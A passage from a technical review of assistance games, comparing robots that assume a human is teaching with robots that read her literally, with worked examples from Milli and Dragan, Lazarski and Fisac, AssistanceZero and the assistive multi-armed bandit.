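For three recipes, this is a speed-up of about 3,500 times, even though the number of options falls only by a factor of 27. The savings multiply because the planner builds each turn's plans from plans for later turns. Adding ingredients made the games harder to solve than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one found no solution within two hours. Approximate planners using the modified update could solve games with seven ingredients, and one of the games had about 10¹⁰ states. The time still grows quickly with the length of the game, and Fisac and colleagues note that planning problems of this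 type are intractable in general.

### A pilot with people

Malik and colleagues also ran what they call a very preliminary study, in which 12 people each cooked with two virtual robots, one trained on the joint solution and the other on IRL. Each task lasted two turns and had three ingredients and two to five possible recipes.

Across all recipe counts, the first robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08). It had a clear advantage with five recipes and none with two, three or four. Each person attempted each number of recipes once with each robot, so the five-recipe comparison rests on 12 attempts per robot. Ten of the 12 people preferred working with the robot that expected teaching.

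The researchers had told the participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that did not, so the result does not establish that people would teach without being told the robot expects it. However, many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both. One described choosing ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as fast as she could. Ten participants had a technical background, which may have helped them guess what the robot would infer.

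### Choosing between codes that work equally well

A planner can choose between two self-consistent ways of playing when one earns more, but in an example from Fisac and colleagues, both earn the same. A human presses a red or a blue button, and the robot then picks up a red or a blue object. The robot always picks up the right object if both players take each button to mean its own color, or if both take it to mean the other color. If the human uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot is always wrong. If each player picked a code at random, they would agree half the time and do no better than if the robot ignored the buttons.

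People usually settle such cases by choosing the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. For example, two people who have to meet but haven't agreed on a time might both choose noon. Lazarski and Fisac use ordinary task behaviour as the focal point. Their method starts with a human who works alone and a literal robot that interprets her actions. It then runs only one round of calculation, which works out how a pedagogic human would act with that robot and how a pragmatic robot should interpret her.

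In their block-building task, take a literal robot whose belief in the other shape starts at 0.25. A block at the side can raise this belief only to 0.40. Suppose that this imagined robot also chooses its own moves with some noise, at β = 1. The human can then expect these total rewards:

| What the human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| the L | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| the other shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |

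A human who wants the L now strictly prefers the top, although both positions are equally correct for the L. Only someone who wants the other shape would use the side, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block there can be certain of the other shape if the human makes no mistakes. The preference for the top depends on the noise in the imagined robot, which would otherwise build the L after either block. This preference weakens as the noise decreases. At β = 5, the advantage of the top shrinks from 0.56 to 0.24, so a real person's mistakes could easily hide it.

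Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round is enough to reach an optimal pair under two conditions: each goal has signals that no other goal shares, and using them does not reduce the human's reward. Their algorithm checks both conditions and takes about as long as planning for a robot that already knows the goal. The office game fails the second condition because teaching reduces the human's reward. The two buttons fail the first because they do nothing by themselves, so someone working alone has no reason to prefer either, and task behaviour cannot supply a focal point.

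The colours could supply one. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) models speakers and listeners who look for a code that works well and stays close to a default meaning they already share. For the buttons, this would favour using blue to mean blue. On several datasets, the model predicted how people interpreted remarks at least as well as models based on best responses or on the usual theory of pragmatic speech.

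Players who share no default can learn a code by trial, as in the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. The human's algorithm plans a code for both players, follows her half of it, and rarely changes it. The assistant's algorithm learns which reply earns the most for each human action, and adapts when the code changes. In the button example, the assistant would try both objects after a blue press and keep the one that earned the reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per round relative to their guarantee shrinks like 1/T^¼ over T rounds, which is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds.

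If the players agree in advance on how the human will use a string of actions to announce a new code, the loss shrinks like 1/√T, or 0.01 after the same number of rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the faster rate is possible without such an agreement.

### Large games and humans who do not plan to teach

Laidlaw and colleagues worked on a far larger game than any of these kitchen tasks. In their Minecraft task, the goal is to build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

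"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" fixes a model of the human and trains the assistant as the best response to that model, instead of planning both policies together. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method hardly helped the human. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. This search requires the rewards and the other player's next action, which here both depend on the house the human wants to build, which is hidden from the assistant. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the block at each location and the human's next action, and bases the search on these predictions.

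The assistant can learn to expect teaching only if the human model teaches. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models and chose one that combines imitation with planning. The imitation part copies 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. In half of the sessions, they had a human assistant who could not see the blueprint. The planning part searches for actions that earn more reward, but it assumes that the other player does nothing. The search therefore ignores how an action would affect what the assistant does, so the model does not plan to teach. Any teaching must come from copying people who taught in the recordings.

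The trained assistant still learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This does not require a pedagogic human. Removing a wrong block earns a reward of 1 in itself, so a literal human would do it too.

Working with the simulated human, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 245 to 179. In a study, 16 people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate one. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on a human who plans to teach, so how much that would help is unknown.

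Their comparison of human models also gives reason for caution about the kitchen solutions, in which the human chooses by long-run value. The two models based purely on reward predicted people's actions very badly, built houses much faster than real people did, and produced the worst assistants. Both had learned to build alone, so the comparison does not test a model that values actions for their effect on the assistant. But in a task this long, a robot that expects people to plan nearly optimally is likely to misjudge them even before it considers whether they are teaching.

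## Choosing a reading when the human may not be teaching

The joint solution of Fisac and colleagues works well when the human teaches and the robot expects her to. But a person may also be literal, meaning that she just does the task without trying to teach, and the robot often can't tell which she is doing. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan ask whether it does more harm to mistake a teacher for a literal human or the reverse.

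### A walk past the grass

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. A human can reach her destination equally well over either surface. If the grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

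Suppose the odds are even at the start and the human takes the pavement. The literal robot's belief that the grass is allowed becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

The pragmatic robot expects that the human would have crossed the grass if she could, so its belief falls to 0. That conclusion is too strong if she is literal, because the correct belief is then 1/3. If she is pedagogic, 0 is correct and the literal robot's belief of 1/3 is too high.

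The two errors are equally large after one walk, but only the literal robot's error reliably shrinks. If a pedagogic human takes the pavement every day because the grass is forbidden, the literal robot's belief that the grass is allowed falls to 1/5 after two walks and 1/33 after five. If a literal human instead takes the pavement on Monday and crosses the grass on Tuesday, the literal robot correctly concludes that the grass is allowed. The pragmatic robot ruled this out on Monday, so the two walks together have zero probability whether the grass is allowed or forbidden, and the robot can't apply Bayes' rule. If it allows for the same small chance of a mistake in either case, the evidence from the two walks cancels out and its belief returns to 1/2.

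The cost of an error depends on what the robot does next. As an invented continuation, let the robot make the same trip once. Crossing the grass earns 3 if it is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, and the pavement earns 0. The robot should then cross whenever its belief that the grass is allowed is above 1/4. After seeing the human on the pavement, the literal robot crosses and the pragmatic robot does not. The average rewards are:

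| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Literal human | 1.00 | 0.75 |

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in the same order in every game where human and robot share a payoff. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot, and U for the expected payoff of a pair. Then

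U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof changes one player at a time:

1. **U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).** The pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot earns more with her. This assumes that the robot knows exactly how she teaches.
2. **U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).** With a literal robot, the human does at least as well by teaching as by acting literally. This assumes that her teaching does not backfire. She need not be a good teacher.
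3. **U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).** The literal robot is a best response to the literal human. This assumes that the robot knows exactly how she behaves when she is not teaching.

The payoff can be reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference, as long as all three steps use the same measure. Milli and Dragan write that a pragmatic robot with a literal human always does worse than a literal robot with a pedagogic human, but the proof also allows ties. In the office game, both robots reply identically to each batch, so the pair earns 69.27 with a teacher and 69.00 with an expert whichever robot the designer chooses. The second assumption can also fail in that game, because a human who makes the even split over more than twice the right range of θ earns less than an expert.

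The two mismatched pairs contain different humans, while a designer can choose only the robot. In the grass example, the literal robot earns 0.50 less than the pragmatic one when the human is a teacher. When she is literal, the pragmatic robot earns only 0.25 less than the literal one. For a given human, then, wrongly assuming that she teaches can be the cheaper mistake. What the ranking does guarantee is that the literal robot has the better worst case, here 1.00 against 0.75. If a proportion p of people teach, the pragmatic robot earns more on average when

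0.50p > 0.25(1 − p), so p > 1/3.

The theorem is therefore a good reason to choose the literal robot if the designer has no idea how many people teach and wants to limit the damage. A designer with a reasonable estimate of p can do better by using that estimate.

### Sixty people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Some of these people were only doing the task, while the others were showing it to a learner. The robot started by treating all eight possible rewards as equally likely, updated its belief after every step and then named the most probable reward. The payoff was the share of correct answers. Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

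The literal robot assumed ordinary noisy rationality. The pragmatic robot assumed that the human also received a bonus at each step of

κ × (new belief in the true reward − old belief in it),

where both beliefs are those of a literal robot. Without discounting, the bonuses along a route add up to κ times the total rise in belief, so a human with a large κ will accept a long detour if it is informative enough. Milli and Dragan took κ and the noise levels from a follow-up study that had chosen them to match these same demonstrations. The pragmatic robot thus had a model of teaching already adjusted to the people it was watching.

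As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. The pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not significant. The pragmatic reading therefore brought no measurable benefit in the case it was designed for, though the result does not establish that it was harmful.

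When simulated teachers followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as expected. The first step of the proof therefore failed with real people because the robot was a best response to a model of a teacher, and the people did not follow that model.

Some of the people showing the task may not have been teaching much. The literal model fit better for 89.7 per cent of the people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0 per cent of those showing it. Each group had about 30 people, so roughly nine of those showing the task behaved more like people pursuing the reward. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

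Another model has each person switch between acting literally and teaching, choosing each step as a teacher with probability α. The single value that best fitted the whole group was 0.5. Even α = 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some of people's steps. For example, if the teaching model gives a step a probability of 0.0001 and the literal model gives it 0.3, mixing in 1 per cent of the literal model makes the step 31 times as likely. Individuals' best values tended to fall into two clusters. In simulations, the pragmatic robot reached 97 per cent when everyone had α = 0.5, but only 90 per cent when people differed as much as the real participants did.

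These mixtures do not explain the whole gap. A pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot, but it did not do so with real teachers. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot handles these departures better. But they count all wrong answers equally, so their results do not show how much reward either robot would have earned. For example, a robot that wrongly thinks cyan tiles are dangerous loses no reward on a grid without cyan tiles.

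The third step of the proof can fail too. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, had one simulated robot arm teach another to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. The learner inferred the goal of a demonstration from how likely its own policy was to produce the same movements. A "pragmatic" learner also received a reward in training whenever it could recognise its own goal from its own movements. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the learners identified this share of the goals:

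| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| Literal teacher | 30.9% | 61.3% |

Here the pragmatic learner with a literal teacher does better than the literal learner with a pedagogic teacher, which reverses the ranking. The theorem does not apply because the literal learner is not a best response to the literal teacher. It interprets demonstrations through its own policy, which is still poor after so few examples. The pragmatic learner's extra training makes it better at recognising goals, and it has no model of the teacher that could be wrong. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the benefit with a literal teacher shrinks to less than one percentage point.

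### Better predictions, worse inferences

An obvious remedy for the pragmatic robot is a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture model, which predicted the teachers' demonstrations much better, but its accuracy did not improve. They use an artificial dataset to show how a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. It contains nine observations of three behaviours by people with two possible goals:

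| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with goal 1 | 2 times | once | never |
| Observed with goal 2 | never | 2 times | 4 times |
| Model A, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model B, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to all nine behaviours together, given the goals. It is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033 for model A and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008 for model B, so A predicts the behaviours better, with a likelihood four times B's.

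The inferential likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the nine goals when it sees only the behaviours and starts each time from even odds. Both models identify the goal with certainty from x₁ or x₃, so only the three observations of x₂ matter. Model A gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after x₂, for a likelihood of (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model B gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3 and goal 2 a probability of 2/3, for a likelihood of

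(1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148.

Model B therefore infers the goals better. The paper prints the second factor as (2/3)³, which would make the result 0.099 and contradict the claim. The exponent should be 2, because the dataset has only two observations of x₂ with goal 2.

In this example, the worse predictor is better at inference because the robot's prior is wrong. Goal 2 occurs twice as often as goal 1, but the robot starts by treating them as equally likely. Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly, but model B's mistake about x₂ happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If the robot started with probabilities of 1/3 for goal 1 and 2/3 for goal 2, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128, so the better predictor would also be better at inference.

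The same thing can happen with correct starting odds if both models are imperfect. Suppose people are equally likely to want a place on the left or on the right. Whatever their goal, nine in ten stroll and one in ten hurries, and eight in ten turn towards their goal at the first corner. One model has the correct probabilities for turns but treats strolling and hurrying as equally likely. Another has the correct probabilities for pace but treats turns as random. The second model gives a typical walk a probability of 0.36 (as a geometric mean), compared with 0.30 for the first. The second therefore predicts better, but a robot using it will identify the goal only half the time, compared with eight times in ten using the first. Milli and Dragan mention the alternative of fitting the model directly for inference, but the calculation is harder because it has to cover every possible reward at once.

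### The case for a robot that responds

In "Corrigible Assistance in One Round", Lazarski and Fisac respond to this work by arguing that pragmatic strategies make the robot more responsive to the human's actions and less prone to overconfidence, even when its model of her is inaccurate. They call a robot corrigible if the human can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed at the start. In an earlier thesis on the same method, *One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski (2026) calls the resulting assistant corrigible by design.

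Their objection to literal robots concerns the same kind of ambiguity as in the grass example. Suppose the human makes a move that is one of k equally good moves for her own goal and one of m for the only other goal. If a literal robot starts with belief b in her goal and takes her to be perfectly rational, its belief rises to

mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

The pavement is the only good route when the grass is forbidden (k = 1), but there are two good routes when the grass is allowed (m = 2). Starting from even odds, one walk can raise the belief that the grass is forbidden to at most 2/3. The block-building task has the same k and m, so the limit for the shape that needs a block at the side is 2b/(1 + b). Milli and Dragan see the remaining doubt as a safeguard against reading too much into the human's behaviour. Lazarski and Fisac consider it a defect, because when b is below 1/3 the robot finishes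 the L whatever the human does.

The proposed remedy is the one-round method, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, in which the robot expects the human to teach an imagined literal robot that chooses moves with some noise. When each goal has its own signals and using them loses no reward, rational players using this method earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start, which is the most any pair can earn.

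Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculating the robot's belief after a block at the side for a range of starting beliefs and noise levels. The study had no human participants, and the pragmatic robot's model of the human was never wrong. Their formulas also give the β that the pragmatic robot must assume before a block at the side will make it build the other shape. Here the imagined literal robot's own noise is fixed at β = 1:

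| Starting belief in the other shape | Literal robot's highest belief after a block at the side | β the pragmatic robot must assume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 270 |

In the last row, the robot has to treat the human as almost infallible. Someone who wants the L gains only 0.02 by choosing the top, so a slightly careless person would often put the block at the side anyway. A designer can set β as high as necessary, or assume perfect rationality, but the robot will then build the other shape whenever the human puts a block at the side, even if they did it by accident or meant nothing by it.

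### What people earn and what they could earn

The rewards in the block task make it possible to check the ranking in Lazarski and Fisac's own game. With a starting belief of 0.25 and no mistakes by either player, the pairs earn on average:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Literal human | 1.50 | 1.25 |

The ranking holds. Half the time, a literal human who wants the L places the next block at the side, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape.

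So the two performance results are compatible. Milli and Dragan compare what pairs achieve when the human behaves in a given way, while Lazarski and Fisac ask what the human could achieve if she chose her moves to suit the robot. She can get either shape with the pragmatic robot but only the L with the literal one.

The papers do disagree about overconfidence, and the block task does not support Lazarski and Fisac when the human is literal. After the human puts a block at the side, the correct belief in the other shape is 0.40. The literal robot has this belief, while the pragmatic robot is certain. Some earlier work that Lazarski and Fisac cite on overconfident robots concerns a different problem. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) study robots whose list of possible objectives leaves out the true one, and expecting the human to teach does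 not add the missing objective.

The value of steering the robot depends on whether people learn to do it. Suppose a literal human wants the L in ten separate games, and the robot starts each one with a belief of 0.25 in the other shape. The pragmatic robot will build the L in five games on average if she never adapts, and in about nine if she always chooses the top after her first failure. If she wants the other shape, a literal robot will never build it, however much she learns. The ranking leaves out the benefit of learning to steer the robot because it assumes that the literal human stays literal.

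Without such learning, the better choice depends on how many people teach. In the block task with b below 1/3, the pragmatic robot earns 2b more than the literal one with a teacher and 1 − 3b less with a literal human. It earns more on average when the proportion of teachers satisfies

p > (1 − 3b) / (1 − b).

For the pragmatic robot to do better, more than 33 per cent of people must teach when b is 0.25, 78 per cent when b is 0.10 and 98 per cent when b is 0.01. If 70 per cent of people taught, as the model fits for the tile demonstrations suggest, the pragmatic robot would do better for any b between 0.13 and 1/3. Above 1/3, the two robots act alike. The pragmatic reading therefore helps with goals that the robot considers fairly unlikely, but it helps with very unlikely ones only if almost everyone teaches.

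### Finding out who is teaching

The people who taught in the tile experiment were told to. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) observed pairs of people who were told only to cooperate and split the work. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and the other could either help by moving blocks or pass. In one position, two moves each brought the true goal one step closer, but moving a free blue block to room C was consistent with six of the 48 possible goals, while lifting a green block off a blue one was consistent with twelve.

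Across 80 pairs and 800 games, useful first moves ruled out more goals than useful moves picked at random (p = 0.002). This is evidence that people inform a partner without being asked, at least when it takes no extra moves, but it does not show what proportion of people do so. Part of the effect may also arise because a free block of the right colour is easier to notice than a hidden one. The helpers were cautious about interpreting these signals, passing on more than 40 per cent of their first turns and becoming more active as they saw more moves.

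A robot could also estimate how each person teaches while it learns her goal. Losey and O’Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, give it a joint belief over the goal θ and the teaching strategy φ, which it updates by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ, φ) ∝ P(a | s, θ, φ) × old b(θ, φ).

In the grass example, suppose the robot initially thinks that half of all people teach. After seeing a person walk on the pavement once, it assigns a probability of 0.20 to the grass being allowed, between the literal robot's 1/3 and the pragmatic robot's 0. If the same person crosses the grass the next day, the robot concludes that the grass is allowed and that she was not teaching, so it can read her next actions literally.

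Losey and O'Malley illustrate this with a robot that sorts ten screws into short and long after a human points out one short screw. Some simulated people choose a short screw at random, while others tend to choose the longest one that still counts as short, which reveals more about the boundary. Averaged over 100,000 simulated people, the robot that learned each person's strategy made fewer errors than robots that assumed the same strategy for everyone. In one test, 90 per cent of people used the informative strategy, but the learning robot started with the wrong assumption that both strategies were equally common. After several rounds with the same person, it still did better than a robot that always assumed the informative strategy.

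They then used grids of 64 cells and simulated people whose demonstrations leaned to varying degrees towards cells with high or low rewards. The robot that inferred this tendency lost significantly less reward than robots that assumed either extreme, in all nine combinations of noise level and number of features. The comparison did not include the ordinary literal robot, which assumes no tendency either way.

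Losey and O'Malley also simulated people whose demonstrations contained noise that none of the strategies the robot considered could account for. With more noise, the robot estimated people's tendencies less accurately, but it still lost about as little reward as a robot that knew those tendencies. The simulations did not involve real people, who may depart from all of those strategies in ways that do more harm than noise. In the tile demonstrations, the pragmatic robot was no more accurate when given a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour.

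## Reporting rewards to a robot that cannot see them

In every game so far, the human knew θ from the start, but someone who asks a robot to help arrange her desk may have to try several layouts before she finds one that suits her. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who learns her reward function from experience. At any moment, she can tell the robot only about the rewards she has received so far.

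### The assistive bandit

The model extends the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player chooses again and again among N options. Each pays out at random around a fixed average that the player does not know, so she has to balance trying options to learn about them against using the one that looks best. Chan and colleagues divide this player's job between a human and a robot. Neither of them sees θ, which now holds the payout probabilities of all the options. Each round has three steps:

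1. The human suggests an option hₜ, based on which options the robot has executed so far and what they paid.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and executes an option aₜ, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees what the robot executed and receives the reward rₜ. The robot does not see the reward.

If μ(a) is the average reward of option a and μ* is that of the best option, regret after T rounds is the sum of μ* − μ(aₜ) over those rounds, where aₜ is the option executed in round t. Only executed options produce a reward, so a suggestion does not directly affect it, unlike the human's actions in the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues.

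The robot can never know more about θ than a player who sees every reward. The human and robot together therefore cannot achieve a lower average regret than R*, the lowest possible in the ordinary bandit.

### Win-stay-lose-shift

Let every reward be 0 or 1, and let the human follow a classic rule called win-stay-lose-shift. If the option that the robot just executed paid 1, she suggests it again. If it paid 0, she suggests one of the others at random:

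hₜ = aₜ₋₁ if rₜ₋₁ = 1, and any other option with equal probability if rₜ₋₁ = 0.

Chan and colleagues prove that a robot paired with this human can achieve R*. Before choosing in round t, the robot knows aₜ₋₁, because it executed it, and has just seen hₜ. The last reward was 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they differ. The robot decoded all the earlier rewards in the same way, so it now knows r₁ to rₜ₋₁, which is everything a player who saw the rewards would know. It can therefore run any policy open to that player, including the one with regret R*.

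The table shows an invented run with four options, A to D. At the start, every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each option. An option with s successes and f failures has an expected reward of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The robot in this example executes the option with the highest expected reward and chooses an untried one if there is a tie.

| Round | Human suggests | Robot infers | Robot executes | Reward, seen only by the human |
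|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | nothing | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | round 1 paid 1 | A | 1 |
| 3 | A | round 2 paid 1 | A | 0 |
| 4 | D | round 3 paid 0 | A | 0 |
| 5 | B | round 4 paid 0 | C | 1 |

In round 4, the human suggests D, but the robot stays with A. After two successes and one failure, A has an expected reward of 3/5, compared with 1/2 for an untried option. When A fails again, its expected reward also falls to 1/2, and the robot tries C. It has no reason to prefer B, because the suggestion of B means only that A failed. The robot will learn C's reward from the sixth suggestion.

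The robot has to compare each suggestion with the option it executed, not with the human's previous suggestion. In round 2 she changes her suggestion from C to A, and a robot that compared the two suggestions would mistake this for a 0.

### A poor rule for someone playing alone

Without a robot, win-stay-lose-shift performs badly in the long run because the human abandons even the best option whenever it fails. She stays with an option for 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, where p is its success probability. If the four options succeed with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, she spends only 48 per cent of her time on the best one, however long she plays. Her regret averages 0.184 per round, or 184 over a thousand rounds. The regret of the best bandit policies grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For these options, it eventually rises by about 8.5 each time the number of rounds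 is multiplied by ten.

The rule is weak because it uses only the latest reward. This does no harm in a game of three rounds with two options that start out equally promising, where no other policy earns more on average. With a fourth round, the rule can lead the human to the worse option. If an option succeeds twice and then fails, its expected reward is still 3/5, but the human leaves it for one with an expected reward of 1/2. A robot that decodes her suggestions remembers the two successes, as in round 4 of the example. She needs to report each reward only once because the robot remembers them all, so she can be easy to help without being a good learner.

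Chan and colleagues compare this rule with a pure code, in which the human calls one option "0" and another "1" and suggests whichever matches the last reward. The robot again recovers every reward and can achieve R*, but a human acting without the robot would do even worse with the code than with win-stay-lose-shift. Suppose option 0 succeeds with probability 0.8 and option 1 with probability 0.6. Because the code makes her leave option 0 every time it succeeds, she would spend two thirds of her time on option 1, whereas with win-stay-lose-shift she would spend two thirds of it on option 0. The code also never leads her to try any other options.

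The code makes sense only as a convention that both players know, like the coloured buttons of Fisac and colleagues. But someone might follow win-stay-lose-shift because it seems a reasonable way to choose, without thinking about the robot, and she would still report every reward. Win-stay-lose-shift is also safer than the code if the robot doesn't know the rule and just executes whatever she suggests, since the pair then does no worse than she would alone.

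### When the robot can recover the rewards

The proof assumes that the robot knows which rule the human follows. A robot that mistakes her suggestions for the choices of someone who already knows what she likes can hurt her more than it helps. The proof also assumes that she always applies the rule correctly. If she gives the wrong signal one time in ten, an option that succeeds with probability p will seem to the robot to succeed with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The options keep their order, but the differences between them shrink by a fifth, so the robot needs roughly 1.6 times as many rounds to tell them apart.

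Each possible reward must also lead to a different suggestion, or the robot cannot always tell which reward the human received. A human with N options can make only N different suggestions, so she can report at most N different rewards. Choosing at random among several suggestions for the same reward does not help, because different rewards still cannot share a suggestion. With four options, she can report up to four rewards, for example by assigning one option to each. A rating from one to five stars would need a fifth option.

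The robot may not need the exact rewards, since it only has to find the option with the highest average. Researchers have studied this problem in networks where a central learner chooses the options and small sensors send back the rewards over a weak radio link. A human in the assistive bandit could use the same methods, repeating the executed option to send a 1 and switching to send a 0.

In *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2021), rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the sensor sends a 1 with a probability equal to the reward. A human who received 0.7 would therefore repeat the option with a probability of 0.7. The average of these signals equals the average reward, and a standard bandit algorithm keeps the same guarantee on its regret up to a constant factor. The method works less well when the rewards vary little. If they average 0.5 with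 a standard deviation of 0.05, the signals have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the robot needs a hundred times as many signals as it would need rewards to estimate the average as precisely.

Rewards with no fixed upper or lower limit need more information. Hanna and colleagues aim to keep regret within 1.5 times what it would be if the learner saw the rewards exactly. Their method uses 3.4 bits per reward on average, and they give a lower bound of 2.2 bits. A suggestion among four options carries at most 2 bits, which is below that bound. However, *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (2025) points out that the bound applies to meeting conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for low regret, so it does not rule out success with fewer bits.

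Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *One-bit feedback is sufficient for upper confidence bound policies*, give the sender a memory so that single bits can convey more. The sender keeps the average of each option's rewards so far and sends a rounded version of it, one bit each time the learner chooses that option. An average of 0.6 is sent as 0.75 with two bits and as 0.625 with three. Longer messages are more accurate but take more rounds, which may be spent on a poor option, so the sender increases their length gradually. In the long run, the learner's regret is no larger than that of the same kind of policy with full sight of the rewards. A person would have to keep a running average for every option and remember which bit comes next, which is much harder than win-stay-lose-shift.

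### What the robot has to remember

When rewards are 0 or 1, the robot does not have to store them in order. For given success probabilities θₖ, the probability of a particular sequence of rewards is the product, over all options k, of

θₖ^sₖ × (1 − θₖ)^fₖ,

where sₖ and fₖ are the numbers of successes and failures of option k. For example, a success with A, a failure with A and a success with B have the same probability in any order. The robot's own choices add no evidence about θ, because it based them on what it already knew. By Bayes' rule, two histories with the same counts therefore lead to the same belief. If all success probabilities are equally likely at the start, the belief about option k is a Beta distribution with parameters sₖ + 1 and fₖ + 1.

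The counts are also enough for choosing what to do next, since they add up to the number of rounds played and so show how many are left. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, uses them as the state from which to compute the optimal policy backwards from the last round. If pₖ is the expected reward of option k, the value of a state is the largest value, over all k, of

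pₖ × (1 + value after a success) + (1 − pₖ) × (value after a failure).

For two options and two rounds, this gives an expected total of 13/12. A robot that did not know the first reward could expect a total of only 1, so the human's single report adds 1/12.

Storing counts instead of full histories saves much memory. With four options, there are 32,768 possible histories over five rounds but only 792 combinations of counts. Over 50 rounds, there are about 10⁴⁵ histories and about 264 million combinations of counts. A human who could speak would also not need to describe her experience in order. "A worked twice and failed twice" gives the robot everything it needs to know about A after four rounds of the example.

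The average alone would not be enough, because one success in two attempts leaves much more uncertainty than 50 in 100. The order of the results starts to matter if the human's tastes change. Five successes followed by five failures may mean that she has tired of an option, but the same ten results would not suggest this if they alternated.

### Fifty rounds in simulation

Chan and colleagues tested the result with four options and 50 rounds, drawing each option's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to act as the robot for each of several simulated humans. They used the rewards to improve the network during training, but its only inputs were the last executed option and the human's current suggestion.

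With the win-stay-lose-shift human, the average regret was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best policy without a robot and 15 for choosing at random. The robot raised this human's total reward by 3.75, more than it did for any other learner, so alone she would have had a regret of about 7.3. In theory, the pair could have done at least as well as the best unassisted policy. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the approximate training method. The results for the Gittins index policy, a near-optimal way of playing alone, support this explanation. The robot could have matched that policy by copying each suggestion, but it lowered the reward by 0.71.

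All the humans in these tests were simulated, and the robot knew which rule each one followed. The tests therefore confirm that a robot can learn to use the reports, but not that real people give them.

### When the human's choices take effect

Win-stay-lose-shift works so well because the robot can ignore what the human suggests. Chan and colleagues also simulated two arrangements in which her choices count. In one, the human and robot take turns choosing an option, and each choice takes effect. In the earlier example, she would have to report a failure of the best option by playing one of the other three, whose success probabilities average 0.4. That would lower the expected reward by 0.4, whereas only suggesting another option would not lower it. To report a success with the worst option, she would have to play it again. As in the office game, she has to choose between more reward now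 and a better-informed robot later.

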